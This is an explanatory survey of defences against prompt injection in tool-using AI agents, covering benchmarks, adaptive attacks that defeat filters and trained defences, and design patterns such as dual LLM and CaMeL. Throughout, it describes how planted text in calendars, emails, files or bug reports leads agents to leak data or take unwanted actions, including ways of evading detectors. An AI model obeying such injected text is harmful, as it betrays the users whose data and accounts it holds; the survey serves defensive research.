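# Defences against prompt injection in tool-using AI agents: design patterns, capabilities and information-flow guards

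## How prompt injection works and why defences moved outside the model

An AI agent is a large language model that runs in a loop and can call software tools to read an inbox, search the web, change a file or make a payment. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone writes text that the model follows as an instruction, although neither the user nor the agent's developer gave that instruction. Planted text can make a chatbot give a bad answer, but it can make an agent delete a record, transfer money or send a private document to a stranger. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes prompt injection in agents as a problem of authorisation, meaning who may cause which action.

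### The agent loop

A model on its own only produces text, and everything an agent does happens because other software acts on that text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant with access to a user's email and calendar that is asked to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". The task needs two tool calls, one to read the calendar and one to send the email, and the loop runs as follows.

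1. The agent's software assembles an input for the model. It contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each available tool, and the user's request.
2. The model generates a tool call, a short piece of structured text with the name of a tool and its arguments. Here the call is for today's calendar entries.
3. Ordinary software outside the model runs the call and fetches the entries.
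4. The software appends the entries to the input, and the model runs again on the whole, now longer, text.
5. The model generates the next call, an email with a recipient and a body. The software sends it and appends the confirmation. The loop ends when the model produces a closing message for the user in place of another call.

Unlike the calendar read, the email is a consequential action, meaning a tool call that changes something or sends data out. The planner is the part of an agent that picks the next call. In this simple design, the model is the planner, and its input contains everything it has read so far.

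Anyone who can send the user a meeting invitation can write text into the user's calendar. If an attacker puts instructions in a meeting's description, the software fetches them along with the other entries and passes them to the model just before it generates its next call. The attacker needs no password and no access to the agent. Content that an outsider could have written or altered is called untrusted data, which includes incoming email, web pages, shared files and many other tool results.

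Researchers call this route indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, such as a customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use one term for both, but most defences that work outside the model address the indirect kind, where the user is the victim.

### One channel for instructions and data

The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection in 2022 after SQL injection, an attack on databases. A website that looks up customers by name might build its database command by pasting whatever a visitor types into a line of SQL, the language of database queries. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name then rewrites the command. Parameterised queries prevented this by separating the command from the visitor's input, a separation that language models lack. The programmer first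 sends the database a query with a placeholder for the name, and the database parses it and fixes its structure. The database then binds the visitor's input to the placeholder, where it can only be treated as a value. Narisetty and colleagues point out that this structural change solved SQL injection, rather than better recognition of malicious queries.

A language model has no equivalent of the placeholder. The system prompt, the user's request and the calendar entries reach it as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Developers mark which part came from whom and train models to give those marks weight, but training produces only a tendency to do so, and no parser enforces it. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the vulnerability to this lack of a formal way to tell instructions from data. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements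 by Zverev and colleagues, who found that current models keep no usable separation between the two, and that neither prompting nor further training reliably produces one.

Defence is also difficult because users often want the data to shape the agent's action, which is less of a problem with SQL. One task in AgentDojo asks the agent to pay a bill in a text file. The file contains the payee and the amount, so an agent that ignored everything in its tool results could not pay the bill. The agent has to take the amount from the file but ignore any sentence that tells it to pay somebody else, even though both are text in the same document.

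### Two harms and a threat model

An injection in the calendar can harm the schedule request in two ways. It can make the agent take a wrong action, such as deleting tomorrow's meetings or sending John Doe a schedule that the attacker has falsified. It can also make the agent send the schedule, or something more sensitive from the inbox, to the attacker. Security engineers call the first a loss of integrity and the second a loss of confidentiality. The two often overlap, since sending a document to an outsider is itself an action, but a defence may protect against one much better than the other.

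How good a defence looks depends on what its designers assume about the attacker. The literature has largely settled on one threat model, which Narisetty and colleagues set out. It treats the system prompt and what the user types as trusted, and retrieved documents, web pages, tool results, file contents, emails, messages from other agents and stored memory as untrusted. The attacker controls the content of at least one untrusted source, knows how the system works, including any defence, and can adjust the attack by trial and error, but cannot change the model's weights or the software that enforces the defence. Designers usually trust the tools' code as well, so they assume that calendar software, for example, works as intended even if the entries it returns may be malicious.

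Calling the model "trusted" means only that nobody has tampered with it. Cleverly written text can still mislead it. Trusting the user is also riskier than it seems, because a user may paste a paragraph from an attacker's website into the request, and the system then treats that paragraph as the user's own words.

### AgentDojo and its measures

Much of the published evidence on these defences comes from AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It has four suites, each simulating a workplace with its own tools, data, user tasks and attacker goals. Each pairing of a user task with an attacker goal from the same suite is a security case, so the number of cases in a suite is the number of user tasks multiplied by the number of attacker goals.

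| Suite | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, cloud files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (flights, hotels, restaurants) | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking (payments, statements) | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The attacker goals range from sending a phishing link to a colleague to transferring as much money as possible. Debenedetti and colleagues left placeholders for the attack in places where an outsider could plausibly write and that the agent will read during the task, such as the body of an email. After each run, fixed code compares the inbox, calendar or bank account with its earlier state to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. Some other benchmarks use a second language model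 as the judge, which Debenedetti and colleagues avoided because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

Nearly every later comparison uses two measures from this benchmark, attack success rate and utility. The attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility has two versions. Benign utility is the share of the 97 user tasks that the agent completes with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of the 629 security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without any side effect that the attacker wanted. The attack success rate means little without utility, because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Over-defence, which means blocking or ignoring harmless content that the task needs, lowers utility.

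The first results, from 2024, were discouraging on both measures. Even without an attack, models solved fewer than 66% of the tasks. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker models failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of cases in the Slack suite, which Debenedetti and colleagues attribute to the large share of tool output that the attacker controls there. The attack addressed the model and the user by name, and guessing either name wrong cut its success rate from about 46% to about 23%. Since small changes to an attack can affect the result this much, a low success rate may be due to a poor attack as easily as a good defence.

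AgentDojo has grown since. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 task combinations, and rates from different versions are not strictly comparable. There are newer benchmarks with harder tasks, but the original four suites are still the common standard for comparison.

### Defences inside the model, and how they fell

The earliest defences left the agent loop unchanged and relied on the model, or a second model beside it, to resist malicious text. Some marked the untrusted text or repeated the user's request after it. Others trained the model on examples of attacks. A third group put a filter, usually a small classifier, in front of the model to catch injections. Designers often reported attack success rates close to zero for these defences.

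In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve such defences again. They objected that designers had tested their defences against a fixed list of known attacks, or with generic search methods that took no account of the defence. They used adaptive attacks, which an attacker adjusts to the defence in place, and for each defence they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes candidate texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the scores to propose better candidates. One version used reinforcement learning, another used a genetic algorithm in which a language model suggested the mutations, and a third followed the model's gradients. The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

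Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences. The clearest comparisons come from AgentDojo, a benchmark on which both old and new attacks were run. Spotlighting marks off parts of the input with special delimiters, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. These defences let through as little as 1% of the benchmark's stock attacks, but both let through more than 95% under adaptive search. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, went from 2% to 96% because its training on a fixed set of attacks had not taught it to resist new ones.

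Filters did little better. Three of the four that Nasr and colleagues tested (Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time. Many of the successful injections read like routine office procedure and didn't look malicious out of context, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also have blocked a lot of legitimate mail. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear in both runs, since those calls must then come from the data. The search beat MELON in 76% of cases when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and in 95% when the attacker did.

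There are reasons to discount these numbers somewhat. Two of the twelve defences target jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers for themselves, so they have little to do with agents. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers ample computing power and, in the tests of filters, the filter's confidence score after each try, which a stranger sending a calendar invitation would not normally see. The rates describe what a determined attacker can eventually achieve rather than the ordinary risk of opening an email, and Nasr and colleagues consider filters worth having against careless attackers. Still, the study makes it hard to trust a near-zero rate from a fixed test set. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded every time.

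### How often current models follow injections

Models have improved a great deal since then. The best evidence is in system cards, where developers report tests of a new model. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 still showed a single attack succeeding 17.8% of the time when the agent used a graphical interface without added safeguards. VentureBeat noted that the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The same model withstood every attack in a restricted coding environment.

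Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, reports that the model's largest gain in agentic safety was in resistance to prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card's results on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and in 2.0% within 15 attempts. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 16.5% of cases against Meta's Muse Spark and in 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In web browsing, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the card reports no successful attack on Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. Opus 4.8 was already close to this in May 2026, when VentureBeat reported a browser attack success rate of 0.5%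 per attempt with Anthropic's safeguards switched on and 31.5% without them. The added safeguards therefore accounted for most of Opus 4.8's resistance in the browser.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the company's newest figures, from September 3, 2026. In OpenAI's own tests, the model's resistance to indirect injection was 99.79%, up from 96.23%. The earlier figure matches the 3.77% attack success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol in an August 3 update, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's public contests, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 8.5% of cases against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. Anthropic's card reports 20.0% for Sol on a Gray Swan benchmark, so the two companies' tests must have differed in their attacks or set-up. Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% therefore can't be used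 to rank the two models.

In OpenAI's internal tests, 0.21% of attacks on Astra succeeded (the complement of 99.79%), compared with 8.5% within 15 attempts for a collection of outside attacks. The internal tests use GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and OpenAI also trained Astra against an attacker of that kind. Nasr and colleagues had written that adversarial training has a record of real robustness only when the attacks keep improving during training, and only against the kinds of attack that the training covers. Astra's results fit that description, although the difference in the number of attempts accounts for some of the gap.

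An attack success rate of 0.2% is probably low enough for an agent that summarises newspaper articles. It is more worrying for an agent that can send email or move money, because attackers can easily repeat an attack. If the single-attempt rate for Opus 5 held outside the laboratory, an attacker who sent the same malicious invitation to 10,000 users of such an agent could expect about 20 successes. The true number might be lower, because benchmark attacks are selected for strength, or higher, because a patient attacker would adapt. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

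### Moving the defence outside

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, like much of the field, think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as agents and their defences both rely on the current kind of language model. They see more promise in designing the system around the model to stay secure even when an injection misleads the model. Software outside the model decides which tool calls can run, and it does not follow instructions in text such as a calendar entry. Another option is to ask the user to confirm each sensitive action, but this gives up part of the automation, and tired users approve actions they should not.

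Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested defences outside the model mostly on fixed sets of attacks, the same method that made the earlier defences look stronger than they were. They expect a fixed rule to be harder to attack than a classifier, but call this a hypothesis.

AgentDojo included an early, simple defence of this type. Before the agent reads any untrusted data, the model lists the tools that the task requires, and the software disables the rest. An agent summarising emails can then read them but not send any, so an injection in one of them cannot make it email data to an attacker. This defence lowered the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 7.5%. It fails when the agent cannot know in advance which tools it will need, or when the user's task and the attacker's goal require the same tools, which Debenedetti and colleagues found in 17% of their cases. For example,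 the agent needs its email tool to send John Doe the schedule, and an attacker could use that same tool to have the schedule sent to a different address.

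## Six design patterns that separate untrusted text from actions

In June 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues proposed a stricter principle than switching off unneeded tools. Once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. At a minimum, the agent must then have no tool that could damage the system's integrity or confidentiality. Its answers must also be harmless, because even an agent without tools can leak a password by writing a web link with the password in the address, which the user then clicks. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, warned that images are worse, because just displaying one sends a request to the server that hosts it.

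In his review of the patterns by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, Willison recommends assuming that anyone who can get text in front of a model has complete control over what it produces next, including tool calls. The principle makes this worst-case assumption, so the patterns limit what any text can do instead of relying on recognising malicious text.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, used proof-checking software to prove a strict version of the principle for agents that settle their plan before they read anything untrusted. If, at the first untrusted read, a monitor permanently revokes every tool that an injection could call, the injection can leak only what the same agent would also leak with a model that ignores injected instructions. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injection amounts to a single tool call, and it covers leaks but not other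 harms such as deleted files. If the monitor instead revokes the tools after the agent has read an untrusted email but before it reads a secret, an injected call can still send out any private data already in the agent's memory.

Such a lock would also stop the agent from sending John Doe the schedule, because the agent has to read the calendar before it can send the email. Most of the six patterns are less strict. They let the agent take some actions after it reads untrusted text, but limit how that text can influence those actions.

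### Why the patterns suit particular applications

A general-purpose agent has powerful tools, often including code execution, and reads material from strangers. Users expect it to solve any task, and some tasks require it to choose its next action based on what that material says, which the principle forbids. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that better models or detectors will make such agents reliably safe. They cite computer vision, where researchers have worked for over a decade on images altered to fool classifiers without solving the problem.

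They therefore ask which useful agents developers can build today that still resist injection. The designer of a narrow application knows beforehand which actions the agent needs and which data it will read, and can remove everything else. For instance, a hotel-booking assistant doesn't need a command line. The resulting agent can't take on arbitrary tasks, a trade-off that Willison called unpopular but realistic.

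Whether narrow agents are useful enough is an empirical question, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues do not test it. They present six design patterns and ten case studies but report no benchmark scores.

### Action-selector

In the action-selector pattern, the model translates a request into an action from a fixed list and never sees the result. A shop's customer service chatbot might have three actions: fetch a link to the customer's last order, open the password settings page, or open the payment settings page. The model reads the customer's message and picks an action. Ordinary software then carries it out and shows the customer the result. Developers can make the actions more flexible by leaving blanks for the model to fill in, such as a product name in a prewritten database query.

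No tool result returns to the model, so instructions planted in an email or a web page cannot reach it. A malicious customer can still word a message so that the model picks the wrong action, but the list should contain only safe actions. An attacker who has tampered with the underlying data can mislead the person who reads it, as on any website.

The pattern rules out all tasks that require the agent to read something, such as summarising an email. It could handle the schedule request only if a developer had already written an action that sends a day's calendar entries to a chosen contact.

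### Plan-then-execute

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model chooses its own sequence of actions but must finish planning before it receives any untrusted text. The agent handles the schedule request as follows.

1. The model receives the request and the descriptions of the tools, but nothing from the calendar. It writes a plan with two calls. The first reads today's calendar, and the second sends an email to John Doe's address, with the body left blank.
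2. Software stores the plan and runs the first call. The calendar entries come back, including one from an attacker, whose meeting description contains instructions.
3. The model turns the entries into a readable message and fills in the blank.
4. Software sends the message to the address in the plan.

If the attacker plants an instruction to send the whole calendar to an outside address, the agent won't carry it out, because the plan contains no such call and the model chose the recipient before it saw the attacker's text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare this to control-flow integrity, which keeps a conventional program to its intended sequence of steps. The attacker can still change the body of the email, since the model writes it in step 3 with the malicious entry in its context. John Doe might receive a schedule with a meeting missing, or a message with a link to a fake login page.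 An injection in the user's own request would also get through, because the model reads that request before it plans.

The recipient is safe here only because the agent knows John Doe's address at the start. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a request to tell "my regular collaborators" about a holiday in their case study of an email and calendar assistant. The assistant must identify these people from recent emails and meetings, so untrusted data can influence the list of recipients. Replying to the attacker's own email is an even harder case, because the reply goes to the attacker. A hidden instruction could make the assistant look up further confidential information and encode it in the reply with invisible characters.

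The system also has to enforce the plan. Dongol lists a trusted interpreter among the conditions for the proof, meaning that ordinary software runs the plan and the model can't skip or alter a step. If the plan exists only as text in the model's input, the model can depart from it. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to implementing the pattern, describes a planner that produces a machine-readable list with a description and a required tool for each step. If a second model checks the plan, the guide recommends a different prompt, persona or model for the check, to make it less likely to repeat the planner's mistakes.

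This pattern is a poor fit for tasks in which one step depends on what an earlier step found. In another of the case studies, an agent answers business questions by writing database queries and code to analyse the results. Under this pattern, the model never receives the query results, so it can chart salaries in a department but cannot write a second query if the first returns incomplete data.

### Map-reduce

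Map-reduce is a method for processing large amounts of data on many computers. Each computer processes one piece (the map step), and a final step combines the results (the reduce step). Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the idea to an agent that has to find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to the accounting department. In a naive design, instructions in one malicious file could lead the agent to read other files and send them to the attacker. In the map-reduce design, a separate model reads each file and returns only a yes or a no. A second model, which can send email, then receives the list of files marked yes.

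Developers can protect the reduce step by writing it as ordinary code that tolerates a few false answers, or by using a model with tools and checking that every answer from the map step has a form that can't contain instructions, such as a number. The model that writes the email has to attach the invoices without reading them, because opening them to describe them would defeat the protection.

An attacker can still get a file that isn't an invoice sent to accounting. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this because the attacker could do the same with a convincing fake invoice and no injection. They apply the same reasoning to an assistant that recommends products from customer reviews. Each review goes to its own model, which rates the product in fixed categories such as price and ease of use. A malicious review can get its product top marks in every category, but so can a dishonest reviewer,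 and neither can affect how the models treat reviews of rival products. In a tool that ranks job applicants, a malicious résumé can raise its own score but can't lower another applicant's.

Dongol turns this reasoning into a formal definition, under which a leak counts against an agent only if no honest-looking input could have caused it. For example, a user may authorise her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injection that obtains the calendar does not count, because a genuine request would have obtained it too. An injection that makes the assistant add a password reset code counts, because no meeting request would have produced one.

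The map-reduce pattern does not suit tasks in which a model has to compare documents or pass on their contents as free text. For example, an agent could count the contracts that contain a penalty clause, but it could not explain how two of the clauses conflict.

### Dual LLM

Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in April 2023, and map-reduce is a special case of it. The privileged model takes the user's instructions, plans the work and can call tools, but never reads untrusted data. The quarantined model reads untrusted data and has no tools, and the designer assumes it may behave maliciously at any moment. The orchestrator, which Willison called the controller, is ordinary software that sits between the two models. It runs the tools, calls the quarantined model and keeps the results in variables. Willison's example is a request to summarise the user's latest email.

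1. The orchestrator passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the latest email and names the result VAR1.
3. The orchestrator fetches the email and stores it under that name. The privileged model does not see the text.
4. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to summarise VAR1.
5. The orchestrator puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt, stores the summary as VAR2 and reports that the summary is ready.
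6. The privileged model writes a reply to the user that consists of a short introduction and the name VAR2. The orchestrator replaces the name with the summary when it displays the reply.

The privileged model, which has the tools, receives only two variable names, whatever the email contains. It can keep planning as long as it receives nothing untrusted, so it does not have to settle every step in advance, as it would in plan-then-execute. Willison allowed one exception, for when the quarantined model sorts text into fixed categories. The orchestrator can then check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it to the privileged model.

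The attacker can still control what the variables contain. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a privileged model that has the quarantined model find an email address in a document, then sends a message to that address. A malicious document can supply the attacker's address, and the privileged model can't detect this because it has no access to the variable's contents. Similarly, in their email assistant, a reply drafted by the quarantined model may contain hidden confidential data or a new injection aimed at a colleague's assistant. In the résumé tool, the privileged model writes a summary with blanks for figures, such as how many more years of experience one candidate has than another, and quarantined models fill them in. An applicant can use an injection to inflate a figure but not to rewrite the rest of the summary.

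Willison himself described the solution as "pretty bad". He expected it to make assistants much harder to build and less pleasant to use, and he worried that one programming mistake would undo the defence by letting untrusted text reach the privileged model. A malicious summary could also persuade the user to copy a block of encoded private data and paste it into the attacker's website. The pattern also excludes tasks in which the privileged model has to read the untrusted text to choose its actions, such as fixing a software bug from a stranger's report, which turned out to be the hardest test for later designs.

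### Code-then-execute

In code-then-execute, the model writes its plan as a program, which can call tools and hand untrusted text to quarantined models. The program for John Doe's schedule has three lines. The first reads the calendar, the second has a quarantined model format the entries, and the third emails the result to his address. Software then runs the program on the real data. As with a simple plan, the attacker can't add a line or change the address, but can alter the body of the email through the formatting step.

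Unlike a list of calls, a program can repeat a step for every person on a list of unknown length, as the holiday announcement requires, and do arithmetic on results. In the booking case study, the program queries several hotel providers, has a quarantined model rate each hotel, and books the best one. A malicious hotel description can raise the hotel's own rating, but it can't make the agent copy the user's personal details into the booking's comment field unless the program already does so. If the program branches on untrusted data, though, the attacker has some influence over which branch runs.

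Code-then-execute doesn't work for tasks where the program can't be written before seeing the data. Google DeepMind's CaMeL develops the pattern in detail, and Willison credited it with addressing a flaw in his dual LLM proposal.

### Context-minimisation

The last pattern, context-minimisation, mainly deals with direct injection, as when a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a discount. The model first turns the customer's message into a database query for current offers. The software then deletes the message, including the instruction about the discount, from the model's input, and the model writes the quote from the query results alone.

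Willison said he was slightly confused by this pattern, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues proposed. He understood it to work only if the returned data can't include any text from the original message. Two medical case studies show how hard that condition can be to meet. In one, a chatbot summarises a patient's symptoms, looks up the summary in a database or passes it to a doctor, and then explains the diagnosis. Deleting the patient's message is not enough if the summary repeats an injection from it. The designer can also delete the summary, or restrict it to a format without free text, but the explanation will then fit the patient less well.

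The other chatbot answers questions about medicines from their leaflets. It uses the question to find the relevant passages, then removes the question before showing or summarising them. The answer therefore always comes from the leaflet, but a user can still manipulate the search so that it leaves out a warning. Context-minimisation also gives little protection against indirect injection, since the model still reads whatever the database returns. It is unsuitable where a good answer depends on how the user worded the question.

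The table compares the six patterns from the point of view of the model that chooses the actions.

| Pattern | What the model sees | What comes out | Injection it stops | What an attacker can still change | Tasks it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The request and a list of allowed actions | One or more actions from the list | Instructions in tool results | The data that the user reads | Any task that requires the agent to read |
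| Plan-then-execute | The request, before any untrusted data arrives | A fixed list of tool calls | Instructions to make other calls | Whatever the plan leaves blank, such as an email's body | Tasks whose next step depends on an earlier result |
| Map-reduce | A yes, a number or a category for each document | An action based on the combined answers | Instructions in one document that target another | The answer about the attacker's own document | Comparing documents or passing on free text |
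| Dual LLM | The request and the names of variables | Tool calls with variables as arguments | Instructions aimed at the model with tools | The content of the variables | Decisions that require understanding untrusted text |
| Code-then-execute | The request, before any untrusted data arrives | A program | Instructions to change the program | The values that the program handles | Tasks that nobody can program in advance |
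| Context-minimisation | First the request, later only the results | An answer written without the request | Instructions in the request that target the answer | The query that the model makes from the request | Answers that depend on the user's wording |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues do not expect any one pattern to be enough for every application and recommend combining them. They also say every agent should follow ordinary security practice, such as running code in a sandbox and having no more access than its user.

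### An easier case: the file assistant

In one of the simpler case studies, an assistant on a personal computer searches for files and acts on them. A user might ask it to move all tax-related PDFs into a folder called Taxes, sort the downloads folder into categories, or identify songs and rename them by artist and title. The attacker controls the contents, and possibly the names, of one or more files and wants the assistant to run harmful commands or leak data.

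The naive design gives the model a command line, which lets it do everything the user asks for. But instructions in any file it reads could make it run any command, and even without an attacker it might delete many files by mistake. Limiting it to a few commands helps less than expected, because some that look harmless are powerful. The search command `find`, for example, can also run a program on every file it matches. Requiring user approval adds little protection, since most people could not tell a dangerous command from a safe one.

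An action-selector would be immune to injection because the model never looks at a file. But the assistant is useful because it can read a file called "scan_0412" and tell that it is a tax document. Without that ability, the developers would have to build the search into the predefined actions.

Plan-then-execute is more useful, but it protects only the details that the plan specifies. If the model commits to two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them, an injection could still make it use those commands to find confidential files and put them on a public network drive. The plan in the schedule example fixed the recipient, but this one doesn't fix which files the commands apply to or where the files go.

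The design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues prefer combines the dual LLM and map-reduce patterns. A controlling model receives the user's request and sets the destination folder. It then starts a separate model for each file, which returns only whether the file is tax-related or which of several preset categories it belongs to. The controlling model acts on these results without receiving the files' contents, so a malicious file can at worst cause itself to be misfiled.

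Renaming song files is harder because artist names and titles are free text, which can't be reduced to a yes/no answer or a category. The software could insert the text into the new filename without showing it to the controlling model, but the attacker would then have some control over a filename that another agent might read later. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concede that some tasks can't be broken up strictly enough for this design.

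### A harder case: the software engineering agent

A coding assistant reads online documentation, installs software packages, and writes and publishes code. Any documentation or third-party code it reads may contain an injection. The attacker may want the assistant to write insecure code, install a malicious package, or send secrets through a web request or a published change.

User approval is a weak defence here too, because a takeover may leave few visible traces. An agent that must ask before downloading a package could instead add a line of code that refers to the malicious package. When the code fails to run, the developer may install the missing package without checking it. A second option is to let the agent consult only trusted documentation and code when it performs sensitive actions. This is safer but severely limits what the agent can do.

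The safest design in the paper is a dual LLM with a strict format. The quarantined model reads the documentation and converts it into a description of the programming interface that lists only the function names and the inputs they accept. The format might limit names to 30 characters. The coding agent sees only this description, without any explanations or examples.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues write that an injection is unlikely to survive the conversion. This is weaker than their own principle, which requires that untrusted input cannot trigger a consequential action. In his review of their patterns, Willison doubted that 30-character function names were safe, since an inventive attacker could choose one that reads as an instruction to delete files.

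### What happened when researchers built such agents

Developers have begun to offer the patterns as ready-made parts. Users of *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents, can assemble a quarantined reader from its components, but they don't have to. Two research projects from the University of California, Berkeley, which share several authors, are more informative because they measured what happens when a privileged model has to act on the content of untrusted text.

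*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) extends Willison's exception for fixed categories. The quarantined model may pass the privileged model whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a preset list, but no free text. The design also limits how many values the quarantined model can send at once, because a long enough series of numbers could spell out a message.

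They built three agents on this principle. In the shopping agent, the quarantined model scores each product review from 0 to 10 for relevance and for how strongly it supports the product. The privileged model receives the median scores and the number of reviews. In the calendar agent, which arranges meetings by email, the quarantined model converts the other person's messages into a list of time slots. The third agent fixes software bugs. Its quarantined model reads a bug report and returns a bug type from a preset list, the likely difficulty of the fix, and the file and line numbers of suspicious code. From these, a planning model that has not read the report writes three possible repair plans. A quarantined judge that has read the report returns only the number of the best plan, and the privileged agent then makes the repair.

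| Agent | Utility without defence | Utility with defence | Attack success without defence | Attack success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar scheduling (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros come from one fixed attack per agent, which on its own would prove little. The argument that a line number can't contain an instruction is better support. The defence barely reduced the success rate in the first two tasks, where a few numbers or time slots give the agent most of what it needs. In bug fixing, the agent succeeded about a third less often, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to how much real bug reports depend on ordinary language. Finding a suitable set of values for that agent also took a lot of trial and error.

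These results have two limits. First, an attacker can still lie, for example by making the quarantined model point to the wrong part of the code, which wastes the agent's effort. Jacob and colleagues regard this as misinformation rather than prompt injection. Second, they treated only the bug report as untrusted and let the privileged agent read the code freely. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues count third-party code as a source of attacks, so their version of the problem is harder.

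In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when no information passes from the quarantined side to the privileged agent, using 232 bug-fixing tasks with injections in the bug reports. An undefended agent running on GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of the bugs and carried out 97.0% of the attacks. With strict separation, no attacks succeeded, but no bugs were fixed either, because the privileged agent did not know what to fix. Planning every step in advance would not have suited the work either, since a programmer has to run the code, see how it fails and revise the diagnosis several times.

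Their own design lets a little free text through. One agent reads the bug report and follows the progress of a second, privileged agent, which can edit the code but can't see the report. At each step, the first agent may send the second a hint of up to 100 characters. Because it knows what the second has already found, it can limit the hint to what to do next. A detector screens each hint, and the privileged agent has instructions to treat hints only as background information. With these hints, the privileged agent fixed 62.5% of the bugs, about as many as the undefended agent. None of the standard attacks succeeded, but the cost per task roughly doubled.

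The design relies on the observation that successful attacks on the strongest current models tend to require long texts. Hu and colleagues tested this with an adaptive attack. They used an automated search to find short malicious hints, then wrote bug reports that told the first agent to copy those hints word for word, which it did every time. Malicious hints got past the detector in 57 of the 232 tasks, and the privileged agent carried out the attack in 11 (4.7% of all tasks). No attack succeeded when the researchers ran those 11 tasks five more times each, so chance played a part. But an attacker can also try more than once, and the researchers claim no formal guarantee.

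## CaMeL: running the plan as a program with capabilities

CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") turns the code-then-execute pattern into a working system. Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. CaMeL keeps the privileged and quarantined models of the dual LLM pattern, and its software also records where each piece of data came from and checks that record before running a tool.

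The record closes a gap in that pattern. Without it, if the quarantined model takes an email address from a malicious document, the privileged model can't tell that the address is the attacker's. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) retells the designers' example, in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and Bob's address is in meeting notes that an attacker may have altered.

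### How a request becomes a program

CaMeL handles a request in six steps.

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted version of Python. The designers chose Python because language models already write it well.
2. A custom interpreter, which is ordinary software, breaks the program into individual operations and carries them out one by one.
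3. When a tool returns data, the interpreter stores it in a variable and attaches a capability. In CaMeL, this is a tag that lists the data's sources and the people who may read it. The privileged model does not see the data.
4. To extract something from untrusted text, the program calls the quarantined model with a question, the text and a type for the answer, such as an email address. The software rejects an answer of the wrong type.
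5. The interpreter tags each new value according to the values it was made from. If the quarantined model finds an address in an email, the address counts as coming from that email.
6. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a piece of code that examines the arguments and their tags. The policy allows the call or refuses it, and the system can ask the user to approve a call that the policy would not allow.

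Only the first and fourth steps involve a language model, so an attacker cannot override the policy check with injected instructions. Willison called CaMeL the first defence against prompt injection he had seen that claimed strong guarantees.

Splitting the work between two models can also protect privacy. Finding an address in a text is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model may be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that hosts the privileged model would then receive the user's request but none of the emails.

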